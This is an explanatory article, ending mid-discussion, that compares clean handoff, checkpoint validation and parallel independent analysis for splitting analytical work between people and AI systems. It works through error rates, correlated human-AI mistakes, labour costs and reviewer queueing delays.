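# Three ways to hand work between AI and human analysts: clean handoff, checkpoint validation and parallel independent analysis

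## The three patterns and how each one works

Many organisations now split analytical work between people and AI systems, usually large language models (programs trained on text that can read and write prose). The AI may sort documents, extract facts or draft conclusions, while people do the rest and answer for the result. Whoever sets up the team has to decide whether the receiving side will use a result as it comes (clean handoff), check it first (checkpoint validation), or do the same work separately and compare (parallel independent analysis).

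Three patterns cover most arrangements. In a clean handoff, one party completes a stage and the other uses the result without systematically checking it. In checkpoint validation, the pipeline stops at set points until a person has checked the AI's output and accepted, corrected or rejected it. In parallel independent analysis, a person and an AI judge the same material without seeing each other's answer. A second person or a panel usually settles any disagreements, a step called adjudication. The names of the three patterns are descriptive. Researchers in medicine, psychology and software engineering use other terms, often several for one arrangement, and do not all distinguish the arrangements in the same way.

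To compare the three patterns, suppose a team has 200 reports on workplace safety training and one claim to test, that the training lowers injury rates. It must judge whether each report supports the claim, yes or no, and then write an assessment of the evidence as a whole. The team consists of an AI system, an analyst, a second analyst with a few hours to spare, and a team lead who signs the assessment.

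### Clean handoff

The AI receives the 200 reports and a written rule for what counts as support, and returns a table of 200 answers. The analyst counts 124 yes and 76 no and writes the assessment from the table. She opens a report when she wants an example, but she does not check the answers for mistakes. If the AI misread report 57, the count includes the error, and nobody is due to look at it again. She could refuse the table or send it back, but no step in the pattern prompts her to.

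The analyst can also hand work to the AI. She reads all 200 reports, and the AI drafts the assessment from her answers without checking them. Her misreadings then pass into the draft, as the AI's did before.

Either way, someone has to be accountable for the result. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes working rules for teams of humans and AI, which have not yet been field-tested. It requires a named person to accept accountability for every AI output before the task begins, even if that person will not read all of it. In the example, the team lead accepts accountability for 200 answers that no human has checked.

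The word "handover" often has a wider meaning. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the transfer of responsibility for an ongoing task from one agent to another. A handover in this sense can happen whether or not the receiver checks anything, and the task may be half done.

### The handoff record

Since the receiver of a clean handoff does not redo the work, a good deal depends on what comes with it. The handoff record for the 200 reports would contain:

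- the sources: which files the AI read, in which versions, and the three scans where the text was barely legible
- the steps taken, including the rule for what counts as support and any report the AI read only in part
- the assumptions, for instance that a fall in near-misses is not a fall in injuries
- the confidence in each answer, with a reason where it is low
- the open questions, such as two reports that seem to describe the same factory.

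*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) sets out a concrete design for such records. The paper is a working draft from the company Brightbeam AI, published in June 2026, with empirical evaluation still to come. Under CHAP, people and AI agents share a workspace, and a service called the Coordinator checks each message and adds the accepted ones to an append-only log, from which participants cannot delete anything. To pass on work, a participant proposes a handoff with task summaries, current status, the next action, blockers and the policy constraints in force. Once the receiver accepts, the Coordinator reassigns the tasks.

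One worked example is a shift change in customer support at three in the morning. The outgoing lead sends a single message that names the sender and the receiving group, lists three ticket numbers and includes a note. One ticket is waiting for the customer, and another is with the legal team. For the third, an AI agent has drafted a reply that quotes an outdated shipping policy, and the lead uses the note to warn the next shift not to approve it as it stands.

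Acceptance in CHAP transfers responsibility without certifying that the content is right. The protocol has no built-in way to separate evidence from assumptions, so the safety-training team would have to write its assumptions and open questions into the note or an attached file. Each model reports its own confidence as a number, and 0.8 from one model may not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

CHAP also covers the case where an AI stops partway. An agent can declare that it abstains, with a category such as insufficient evidence or a limit on its authority, and the Coordinator passes the task to a suitable person. The handoff contents are similar in *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a design for agents that call for help when they are failing. The person receives the conversation log, the original request, any partial outputs, the state of the task, and a summary of what the agent was attempting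 and what triggered the handoff.

Records differ in form as well as content. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), a study of handoffs between AI agents, compares the complete history, the most recent part of the transcript verbatim, a narrative summary, and a "structured state" that separates facts, commitments, prior actions and remaining work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) give coding agents a note with fixed fields for changed files, test evidence, uncertainty, the risk of undoing the change, and what to verify. They instruct the successor to treat the note as historical evidence and check it against the code before relying on it. An analyst who followed that instruction for all 200 answers would no longer be doing a clean handoff.

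It also helps to know where each statement in a record came from. Bishop and colleagues explain that system logs are precise and timestamped but miss anything the system wasn't set up to record. A person's own account includes intentions and plans but has omissions and memory errors. If a summary blends the two, the receiver cannot tell which statements are supported by the log, which rest on memory, and where the two sources conflict. Hospitals have long used fixed templates for shift reports, such as I-PASS and SBAR. These prompt the sender for the right items, but the sender still has to remember and supply them.

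Someone who receives a complete record may still not understand it. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for instance, can transfer a conversation to a human representative with its history and variables. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) counts this as a transfer of context only, because the documentation describes no test of whether the representative has understood that context.

### Checkpoint validation

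The AI again gives an answer for each of the 200 reports, but the assessment cannot begin until the analyst releases the answers. She sees each report beside the AI's answer and the passage it cites. She accepts the answer, corrects it, or rejects it and sends the report back. Once she has released all 200, the AI drafts the assessment, and the work stops again while she checks the draft. She can halt the job at either point. Signing off also makes her responsible for the check, while the lead is still responsible for the assessment.

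Shahid and colleagues say a reviewer at such a stop can approve, reject, abstain, escalate to someone else, or override. An override approves a changed version and records the change and the reason for it. It can also carry a flag that shows whether the reviewer reworded the AI's decision or replaced it with a different one.

This is a staged review because the analyst checks the work after each stage. Under final review, the AI would do both stages in one run and the analyst would see only the finished assessment. By then, the misreading of report 57 would be hidden in a sentence such as "roughly three in five reports support the claim". To find it, she would have to trace the sentence back to the table and the table back to the report.

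The analyst may also check everything or only a sample. Bara suggests that teams without a track record start by sampling 20 per cent, which here means 40 reports. The other 160 pass unread, so they are in effect a clean handoff. A random sample is mainly useful for estimating the error rate of the whole batch. If 10 of the 40 answers are wrong and the analyst corrects only those, she should expect about 40 more mistakes among the 160 she did not read. The sensible response is to stop the batch, and the team needs a rule for that in advance. Under Bara's rules, checking tightens immediately after a critical error, and any team member can trigger this without formal approval.

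In Bara's scheme, full review comes before delivery and sampling comes after it. At the loosest level, people only watch for breaches of set limits and carry out periodic audits. Sampling counts as checkpoint validation only if the batch is held until the result is in, because a sample taken after delivery can't prevent faulty work from being delivered.

Reviewers can also choose the sample by task and model confidence instead of at random. Shahid and colleagues sketch a rule that requires full review for critical tasks and for outputs with a reported confidence below 0.70, a spot check between 0.70 and 0.85, and a sample or no check above that. This directs reviewers to low-confidence answers, so most mistakes made with high confidence go through.

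Throughout, the analyst sees the AI's answer before she decides. This exposes her to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when checking it oneself would have shown it was wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use broader terms: overreliance for accepting inaccurate advice, and underreliance for rejecting accurate advice.

### Parallel independent analysis

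The analyst and the AI each get the 200 reports and the same written rule, and neither sees the other's answers. The analyst enters hers in a form that locks when she submits it. A simple program then compares the two sets of answers. If they match on 170 reports, those answers stand and the other 30 go to adjudication. The team then has one settled set of answers and can begin the assessment.

In parallel independent analysis, nobody reviews the AI's work directly. Only a disagreement between the analyst and the AI holds a report back, and neither can approve a disputed answer alone. The lead is responsible for the column of settled answers, because the analyst may never learn which of her answers were kept.

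Teams can settle the 30 disputed reports in several ways:

- The same analyst looks again, now with the AI's answer beside her own. This needs no extra person, but the judge is someone who has already committed herself.
- The second analyst reads them. He may see both answers and the reasons for them, or he may work blind. In the version that Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, call displacement, the first evaluator never learns that the AI disagreed, and the two people do not communicate.
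- A panel decides. CHAP provides for several voting rules: approval by any one member, approval by all, a quorum, a weighted vote, and a weighted vote with a veto.

The hybrid confirmation tree is an exact procedure for parallel independent analysis with a second analyst. The first analyst and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their decision stands, and if they differ, the second analyst breaks the tie. On a yes/no question, the second analyst must side with one of them, so the outcome is a majority of three. In the example, the first analyst judges 200 cases and the second judges the 30 where the first analyst and the AI differ, for a total of 230 human judgments.

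This pattern misses an error when the analyst and the AI both misread a report, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match and so pass as agreement. If the analyst and the AI are each wrong on 20 reports and their mistakes are unrelated, chance would lead both to misread about two of the same reports. But if they disagree on 30 reports, then 15 misled only the AI and 15 only the analyst, which leaves five that misled both. Such errors are called correlated errors, meaning that two judges make them on the same cases more often than chance would produce. An ambiguous summary at the top of a report, for example, could mislead both a person and a language model. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) treats this correlation between human and AI answers as critical to how well such a procedure performs.

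The written assessment fits the pattern less easily. Two essays can't be compared as directly as two yes/no answers, so someone would have to break both into separate claims and compare those. A team can also change pattern between stages. It might judge the 200 reports in parallel, give the AI the settled column of answers to draft from, and add a checkpoint for the draft.

### A first answer before the AI's

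One common arrangement lies between checkpoint validation and parallel independent analysis. After the analyst reads report 57 and records "no", the screen shows her the AI's "yes", and she keeps or changes her answer. Cabitza and colleagues class this as inhibition, because the design withholds the AI's advice until she has answered. Other names for the arrangement are human-first and sequential.

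The first half is the same as in parallel independent analysis, since the analyst and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. The second half resembles checkpoint validation, since one person makes the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. She gives two answers per report, 400 over the whole job, so the team can see afterwards how often she switched and in which direction. If the team didn't show her the AI's answers and instead sent her disagreements with the AI to the second analyst, the process would be parallel independent analysis again. A parallel analysis in which the same analyst settles her own disagreements is nearly identical to the human-first arrangement, except that she settles them in one batch at the end.

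### What the literature calls them

Studies seldom use these three labels, so a reader has to look at who saw what, and when. Cabitza and colleagues use "replacement" to mean that people take no part in the decision. That describes the 200 answers in a clean handoff, although a person still writes the assessment. In what they call "traditional" support, the person sees the case and the AI's advice together and then decides. In breast screening, "double reading" means that two readers examine the same mammogram, and the term predates AI.

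| Pattern | Terms in the literature | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Clean handoff | Replacement (Cabitza and colleagues); delegation (Bara) | Delegation, as Bara uses it, often includes a full review |
| Checkpoint validation | AI as advisor (Berger and colleagues); traditional, AI-first or concurrent support (Cabitza and colleagues); human review | An advised person makes a decision of her own, while a reviewer accepts or rejects finished output |
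| Between checkpoint validation and parallel independent analysis | Inhibition, human-first, sequential (Cabitza and colleagues) | The first answer is independent, but the final one is not |
| Parallel independent analysis | Displacement (Cabitza and colleagues); hybrid confirmation tree (Berger and colleagues); double reading | Double reading fits only if neither reader sees the other's result |

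### Counting errors, labour and delay

In checkpoint validation, if the AI gets 20 of its 200 answers wrong and the analyst finds 14 of them, her catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer finds, is 70 per cent. She misses the other six. If she also changes two correct answers to wrong ones, the assessment contains eight residual errors, which are errors that remain after all checks, whoever made them.

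In everyday work, nobody knows the true number of mistakes. If a reviewer corrects 14 answers, the team can't tell from her corrections alone whether she found nearly all the mistakes or only half of them. Bara therefore proposes that teams with some experience plant known errors among the outputs and count how many the reviewers detect.

Verification cost is the human labour spent checking whether an output is right and correcting any errors. For report 57, this means opening the file, finding the relevant passage, comparing it with the AI's answer and fixing the table. A clean handoff requires almost none of this labour at the moment of transfer, though somebody may have to do the checking later if the assessment is challenged.

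Labour time is the hours people work, while elapsed time is the total time from start to result, including waiting. If the AI finishes on Monday morning and the analyst isn't free until Thursday morning, three hours of checking add three hours of labour time but more than three days of elapsed time. In parallel independent analysis, the analyst and the AI can start at the same time, but the 30 disputed reports still have to wait until the second analyst is available.

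## What probability theory predicts about errors

For a yes/no judgment, we can use basic probability to estimate how many errors each pattern leaves. Let H be the chance that an analyst working alone answers correctly, A the chance that the AI does, and d the reviewer's catch rate. For the 200 reports, suppose H = 0.80, A = 0.85 and d = 0.60. These invented values replace the earlier counts for the same reports. On average, an analyst alone would get 40 reports wrong and the AI 30.

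### Deriving the formulas

In a clean handoff the accuracy is simply A, and all 30 errors remain.

At a checkpoint, the AI's correct answers pass through and the reviewer repairs a share d of the wrong ones:

A + (1 − A)d = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.94

That leaves 12 errors, provided the reviewer never overturns a correct answer. If she overturns a share f of the correct answers, accuracy drops by A × f. With f = 0.02, she overturns 3.4 of the 170 correct answers, and the total number of errors rises to 15.4. A reviewer who ignored the AI's answers and entered her own would have d = 0.80 and f = 0.20, which gives an accuracy of 0.80, the same as if she had worked alone. A checkpoint therefore helps only if the reviewer overturns wrong answers much more often than right ones.

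In parallel independent analysis with a second analyst as tiebreaker, the final answer can come out right in three ways:

- The analyst and the AI are both right: HA = 0.68.
- The analyst is wrong, the AI is right, and the second analyst sides with the AI: (1 − H)AH = 0.136.
- The analyst is right, the AI is wrong, and the second analyst sides with the analyst: H(1 − A)H = 0.096.

Cabitza and colleagues add these up in the same way. The sum is an accuracy of 0.912, which leaves 17.6 errors. Six of them are reports that the analyst and the AI both get wrong, which nobody checks again because the two agree. The other 11.6 come from the 58 reports on which they disagree, because the second analyst gets a fifth of those wrong.

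| Arrangement | Accuracy | Value in the example | Residual errors in 200 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst alone | H | 0.80 | 40 |
| Clean handoff | A | 0.85 | 30 |
| Checkpoint validation, no correct answers spoiled | A + (1 − A)d | 0.94 | 12 |
| Parallel independent analysis | HA + (1 − H)AH + H(1 − A)H | 0.912 | 17.6 |

The human-first arrangement, where the analyst answers before seeing the AI's answer, has a similar formula. Cabitza and colleagues count the cases where both are right, then add the disagreements that the analyst settles correctly. If she settles 80 per cent of them correctly, the result is again 0.912. In theory, therefore, a second analyst is worth having only if he judges the disputed reports better than the first analyst does when she reconsiders them.

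### The break-even catch rate

The checkpoint leaves 30 × (1 − d) errors, which equals 17.6 when d is about 0.41. So with these values, parallel work leaves fewer errors than the checkpoint only if the reviewer catches fewer than about 41 per cent of the AI's errors.

It's easier to see where this number comes from if parallel work is treated as another way of correcting the AI. The AI's wrong answer gets overturned only when both analysts read the report correctly, which has probability H², or 0.64. But two analysts who are both wrong will also outvote an AI that is right, and that happens to a share (1 − H)², or 0.04, of its correct answers. Since there are A/(1 − A) correct answers for every wrong one, the break-even catch rate is:

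d* = H² − (1 − H)² × A/(1 − A) = 0.64 − 0.04 × 5.67 ≈ 0.41

If the human analysts are more accurate, the checkpoint reviewer must catch a larger share of the AI's errors to match parallel work. With H = 0.90, that share is about 75 per cent. A more accurate AI reduces the share, because there are more correct answers for two mistaken analysts to outvote. With H back at 0.80 and A at 0.90, it is 28 per cent. The reviewer must also make up for any correct answers they overturn. If they overturn 2 per cent of them in the original example, they must catch about 53 per cent of the errors.

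So a team can't choose between the two patterns on accuracy without some estimate of d.

### When the analyst and the AI make the same mistakes

The formula for parallel work multiplies the analyst's chance of error by the AI's, which is valid only if their errors are independent. Working separately doesn't guarantee that. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently, using 27 versions of one program. Ganssle, who edits *The Embedded Muse*, reports that each version went through a million tests and that many failed on the same inputs. He also quotes the paper's conclusion, which rejects independence at the 99 per cent confidence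 level for that particular problem.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Later work has mostly agreed with the experiment. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a partial replication by Hatton on a different problem, which also found that the versions did not fail independently. Hatton later argued that using several versions can still improve reliability when their failures are correlated.

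*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists shared readings of ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar reasoning among the programmers as reasons the programs failed together. The analyst and the AI also work from one specification, the written rule for what counts as support. If the rule doesn't cover how to treat a fall in near-misses, they may make the same wrong guess.

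The effect on the 200 reports depends on r, the correlation between the analyst's errors and the AI's, which is zero under independence. The probability that both are wrong becomes:

(1 − H)(1 − A) + r × √(H(1 − H)A(1 − A))

With r = 0.3, the wrong agreements rise from 6 to about 14.6. Disagreements fall from 58 to 41, so the comparison looks more reassuring even though the results are worse. If the second analyst still gets 80 per cent of the disputed reports right, about 22.7 errors remain instead of 17.6, and 14.6 of those are in answers that nobody examines again.

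The break-even catch rate falls to about 24 per cent. Correlation can still do harm at a checkpoint. A measured catch rate already includes its effect, but an assumed one may not. With r = 0.3, an analyst working alone would be right on only about half of the reports that the AI gets wrong, compared with 80 per cent if their errors were independent. To reach an assumed catch rate of 60 per cent, the reviewer would then have to do better on those reports when she can see the AI's answer than when she can't.

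A correlation near 0.3 is realistic for at least one task. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and four AI models could tell synthetic images from real ones, and compared which of them were right on each of 999 images. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.34 between human raters and any single model, and 0.66 to 0.84 between models.

Independence may be harder to achieve with text. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and language models on everyday reasoning and found that they made similar mistakes. One fairly small model, gemma-4-12b, matched individual participants as closely as the participants matched each other in 15 of 22 combinations of task category and prompt format. On tasks like these, an AI would be no more independent of the analyst than a colleague is.

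It isn't safe to guess r from a list of known weaknesses either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors and language models, gives the example of anchoring. A doctor anchors by fixing on a first impression, while a model may do something similar because of the content and order of its prompt, so the two may go wrong on different patients. But a model trained on medical writing may have absorbed the same shortcuts that mislead doctors. The paper concludes that each site has to measure how much the errors overlap on the same cases. To do this, a team with the 200 reports would need a sample with known answers.

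### Why a second AI is a weak substitute for a second person

A team short of analysts could run two AI systems in parallel and have a person review only the reports on which they disagree. If each system were 85 per cent accurate and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on an average of 4.5 of the 200 reports. Recent measurements suggest that the actual number would be much higher.

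Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. The three models come from different companies and were 91 to 93 per cent accurate on one test set. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. If the errors of the two systems reading the 200 reports had a correlation of 0.56, both systems would be wrong on about 19 reports.

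Better models don't seem to solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even across companies and model designs. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.20 among a group of small open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) on the same test set, but these models were also far less accurate.

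*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the safety-training example. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as these nine, using the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is their average error correlation. With nine judges and r = 0.391, the answer is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time.

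Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who were divided on some items, so a few of the models' errors may be defensible readings. This disagreement can't explain most of the result, because difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, accounted for only 6.8 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Forecasting shows the same contrast between people and models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters. A person is therefore probably the better choice for an independent second reading, unless that person asks a chatbot for help.

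### When parallel work beats the AI, one analyst or three

The hybrid confirmation tree is parallel independent analysis with a human tiebreaker, so its accuracy formula is the one above. Under independence, and with analysts who do better than chance, some algebra gives exact conditions for when it wins:

- It beats one analyst whenever A is above 0.5, so any AI that does better than a coin toss helps.
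- It beats a majority vote of three analysts whenever A is above H, because the tree is that same vote with the AI in place of one analyst.
- It beats the AI alone whenever A is below H²/(H² + (1 − H)²), which is about 0.94 for H = 0.80.

When the analysts' accuracy is 0.80, the tree beats all three alternatives if the AI's accuracy is between 0.80 and 0.94. Three analysts voting would leave 20.8 errors, against 17.6 for the tree, and would need 464 human judgments instead of 258. Above 0.94, the AI makes fewer errors alone than in the tree. At 0.97, for example, it would leave six errors alone and about ten in the tree. The range is much narrower with weaker analysts. At H = 0.60, it is only 0.60 to 0.69.

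The AI can also be less accurate than the analysts and still be useful. Cabitza and colleagues calculate that if analysts are right 85 per cent of the time and the team wants to reach 90 per cent, an AI that is right about 70 per cent of the time is enough.

Correlation shrinks this range. *The hybrid confirmation tree* models it by assuming that the AI and the second analyst each copy the first analyst's answer with some probability and otherwise decide independently. The copying is a modelling device that can produce any chosen amount of overlap. If both are highly correlated with the first analyst, the tree cannot beat both the AI alone and three analysts, whatever the AI's accuracy. If the analysts' answers are more correlated with each other than with the AI's, the tree can beat three analysts even when the AI is somewhat less accurate than they are, but beating the AI alone becomes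 harder.

Suppose that, on the 200 reports, the first analyst's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the AI's errors and with any other analyst's. The second analyst then tends to repeat the first one's mistakes on the disputed reports. The tree leaves about 28 errors, compared with 30 for the AI alone and about 31 for three analysts voting, and loses almost all of its gain over a clean handoff.

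Real data look more like this than like the independent case. *The hybrid confirmation tree* applied the procedure to six existing data sets on skin cancer, faked videos, world events and criminal rearrest. In all six, the procedure beat a majority vote of three people but lost to the machine alone, as the model predicts from the correlations and accuracies in those data. An earlier paper, *Confirmation trees* (2023), reported that the procedure beat both experts and algorithms at diagnosing skin lesions, but the later and broader result is the safer guide. Parallel work is a good replacement for a panel of people, but a team can't count on it to beat a strong AI.

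### Does a person with AI advice do at least as well as the AI?

Cabitza and colleagues assume that a person who sees the AI's answer before deciding will be at least as accurate as the AI alone, because someone who blindly followed the advice would match the AI exactly.

That assumption holds for blind followers, but most people follow some advice and reject some. A reviewer does worse than the AI alone whenever she spoils more correct answers than she repairs wrong ones. In the example she repairs 18 of the AI's 30 errors, so she would have to spoil more than 18 of its 170 correct answers, about 11 per cent. The assumption becomes less safe as the AI improves. If the AI is 95 per cent accurate and she repairs the same share of errors, she repairs only six, and spoiling seven of the 190 correct answers would leave the team worse off.

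Cabitza and colleagues' experiments with doctors partly support the assumption. In both studies where doctors saw the AI's advice from the start, they beat the AI, scoring 84 per cent against its 80 on knee scans and 82 against 70 on heart tracings. But the AI in both was simulated, and a simulated system may share fewer errors with doctors than a real one would. When doctors answered first and saw the advice afterwards, they did worse than the AI in three studies out of four. The assumption doesn't formally cover that arrangement, but those doctors also saw the advice and could have followed it.

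Other evidence is less favourable. *The hybrid confirmation tree* cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI often did worse than the better of the two working alone. It seems wiser to measure how many correct answers reviewers change to wrong ones than to assume that advice can't hurt.

The other formulas had a mixed record in the same four studies. The one for parallel work predicted the results to within about four percentage points. It also correctly implied that parallel work would be less accurate than the AI on the heart tracings, where the doctors alone were right only 54 per cent of the time. With the published inputs, the human-first formula missed the observed accuracy by roughly 7 to 13 points in three of the four studies. One likely reason is that the published measure of how well doctors used the advice also counts changes in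 their confidence, so it doesn't quite match the input the formula needs.

### What the formulas leave out

All these formulas treat every error as equally bad and use one accuracy figure for all cases, which can be very misleading when "yes" is rarely the correct answer. Suppose the team wants to find reports that mention a death, and only 10 of the 200 do. An AI that always answered "no" would be 95 per cent accurate but find none of the 10.

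The formulas are more useful when applied separately to the two kinds of report. If the analysts and the AI each recognise 70 per cent of the reports with a death and 95 per cent of those without one, and their errors are independent, parallel work with a tiebreaker misses about 2.2 of the 10 deaths and raises about 1.4 false alarms. Its overall accuracy is 98 per cent, even though it misses more than a fifth of the deaths the team was looking for.

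The team could instead flag a report if either the first analyst or the AI marks it "yes". That would miss only 0.9 deaths but raise 18.5 false alarms, and overall accuracy would fall to about 90 per cent. It is still the better rule if a missed death is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

There are settings between these two rules. Many AI systems give a probability, and the team decides how high it must be to count as a "yes". *The hybrid confirmation tree* points out that if the cut-off is so low that the AI's answer is always "yes", one analyst's "yes" is enough to settle the case. If it is so high that the AI's answer is always "no", both analysts have to say "yes". A cancer screening programme might choose a low cut-off, while an investor who fears bad deals might choose a high one.

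When a question has more than two possible answers, two wrong answers can differ, so a comparison should expose more errors, and the tiebreaker may prefer a third answer that neither side gave. Comparison helps less if people and AI systems tend to choose the same wrong option, as AI systems often do with each other. On one set of questions with four options, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found 87 per cent agreement on the same wrong option among failing models. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent.

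H and A are undefined for the written assessment until someone decides what counts as one error. Even if the team counts errors claim by claim, the claims in one essay depend on each other, and one misread report may affect several of them. Omissions are harder still, because if the analyst and the AI both leave out an important study, their drafts contain no conflicting claims about it to send to adjudication.

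## What the patterns cost in labour and delay

In the 200-report example, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the AI's errors leaves 12 errors, compared with 17.6 after parallel work and 30 after a clean handoff. To estimate the labour involved, suppose an analyst needs 12 minutes to judge a report unaided and 4 minutes to check the AI's reading against the passage it cites. Correcting an error or settling a disagreement takes another 12 minutes. These times are invented and exclude the cost of running the AI.

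### Labour time

A clean handoff counts as 0 minutes. At the checkpoint, the analyst checks 200 answers and corrects the 18 errors she finds:

200 × 4 + 18 × 12 = 1,016 minutes

In parallel work, she judges all 200 reports herself, and the second analyst settles the 58 disagreements that theory predicts:

200 × 12 + 58 × 12 = 3,096 minutes

An analyst working alone would spend 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours. Parallel work therefore takes three times as much labour as checkpoint validation and, at this catch rate, leaves more errors.

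Parallel analysis makes more sense for a team that already has someone reading every report. Adding the AI and a tiebreaker adds 696 minutes of labour and removes 22.4 of the analyst's 40 errors, or about 31 minutes per error. A team that starts from a clean handoff spends about 250 extra minutes for each error that parallel work removes. Compared with a majority vote of three analysts, where the third reads only the reports the first two disagree on, parallel work cuts labour from 5,568 minutes to 3,096.

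Labour can also fall for a bad reason. When the analyst's errors and the AI's errors have a correlation of 0.3, parallel work takes about 2,890 minutes. The team saves more than three hours only because fewer errors show up as disagreements.

### What an error has to cost before checking pays

Suppose each residual error has a price, measured in minutes of an analyst's time. It might stand for the work of fixing the assessment after publication, or for the harm the error does. A checkpoint is cheaper than a clean handoff when that price is above

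c/((1 − A)d) + k = 4/(0.15 × 0.60) + 12 ≈ 56 minutes

where c is the time for one check, k is the time for one correction, A is the AI's accuracy and d is the catch rate. The reviewer checks about 11 reports for every error she finds, which takes 44 minutes, and then spends 12 minutes fixing it.

The more accurate the AI, the more reports the analyst has to check to find each error. If the AI were 99 per cent accurate, checking would break even only if each correction saved more than 11 hours of work. A team that keeps the same checkpoint through several generations of AI may therefore spend many hours on each correction.

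The table adds the priced errors to the labour. It includes a second checkpoint with a catch rate of only 20 per cent.

| Arrangement | Labour (minutes) | Residual errors | Total at 30 minutes per error | Total at 2 hours per error | Total at 8 hours per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean handoff | 0 | 30 | 900 | 3,600 | 14,400 |
| Checkpoint, catch rate 60% | 1,016 | 12 | 1,376 | 2,456 | 6,776 |
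| Checkpoint, catch rate 20% | 872 | 24 | 1,592 | 3,752 | 12,392 |
| Parallel independent analysis | 3,096 | 17.6 | 3,624 | 5,208 | 11,544 |
| One analyst alone | 2,400 | 40 | 3,600 | 7,200 | 21,600 |

If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors, parallel work never takes the fewest minutes overall, however many minutes each error adds. If the reviewer catches 20 per cent, clean handoff takes the fewest up to about 145 minutes per error, the checkpoint from there to about 348 minutes, and parallel work above that. If the reviewer catches fewer than about 11 per cent, the checkpoint never takes the fewest, and clean handoff does so up to 250 minutes per error and parallel work above that.

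The catch rate also depends on how much time the reviewer has. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the reviewer time available. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners who had fewer hours per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, of which a smaller share were valid. Suppose the analyst has only 600 minutes for the 200 first checks and so spends 3 minutes on each report instead of 4. If that lowers her catch rate from 60 to 40 per cent, the checkpoint leaves 18 errors, slightly more than parallel work leaves.

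Checking a random sample doesn't reduce the time needed to remove each error. If she checks 40 reports, she spends about 203 minutes and removes 3.6 errors, which is still 56 minutes per error. So if checking one report at random is worthwhile, checking all of them is too.

### Waiting for a reviewer

The patterns can rank differently on elapsed time than on labour. Parallel work can overlap because the analyst starts reading when the AI does. If the program compares each pair of answers as soon as she locks hers, the second analyst can settle disagreements while she continues, and the job takes little more than her 40 hours. If the program compares the answers only at the end, his 11.6 hours add to her 40.

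Checkpoint validation makes the work wait for a person. In the example, this pattern still finishes first if the reviewer is available immediately, because she needs only 17 hours. It no longer finishes first if the AI's answers wait more than about 23 working hours, or roughly three days, for her.

Many teams receive a steady flow of items instead of one batch. For a single reviewer, a textbook queueing formula gives the average time from an item's arrival to its release as 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of items she can check per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour. If each check takes 4 minutes, she can handle 15 items an hour. When 12 arrive per hour, the average time to release is 20 minutes, including 16 minutes of waiting. The average rises to 60 minutes when 14 arrive per hour, and at 15 or more the backlog grows without limit.

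The formula assumes that items arrive at random and that checking times vary a good deal. Items therefore sometimes arrive in clusters, and at other times the reviewer is idle and cannot make up the lost time later. Waits would be shorter if items arrived regularly and each check took the same time.

It is easy to overestimate μ by counting only the time spent checking. The reviewer in the example can check 15 reports an hour, but correcting errors raises her average to 5.08 minutes per report and lowers her capacity to 11.8 an hour, so she can't keep up with the 12 that arrive each hour. Parallel work would need even more people, since 12 reports an hour would require at least three analysts for the first readings alone.

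Near capacity, even slightly longer checks cause long delays. With 12 outputs arriving an hour, lengthening each check from 4 minutes to 4 minutes 15 seconds raises the average time an output takes to clear review, including waiting, from 20 minutes to about 28. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this effect in a model of how much a reviewer should check. Each extra minute spent on one output delays everything behind it. The total delay this adds depends on how busy the reviewer is, which depends on how much she checks. A rule that works in a quiet week may therefore require too much checking in a busy one.

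### Where to place checks in a chain of steps

Suppose the AI did the whole job in five steps: find the reports, extract the relevant passages, judge them, count the answers and draft the assessment. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all five steps succeed in about 77 per cent of jobs (0.95⁵). Without checks, about 23 in 100 jobs would contain an error.

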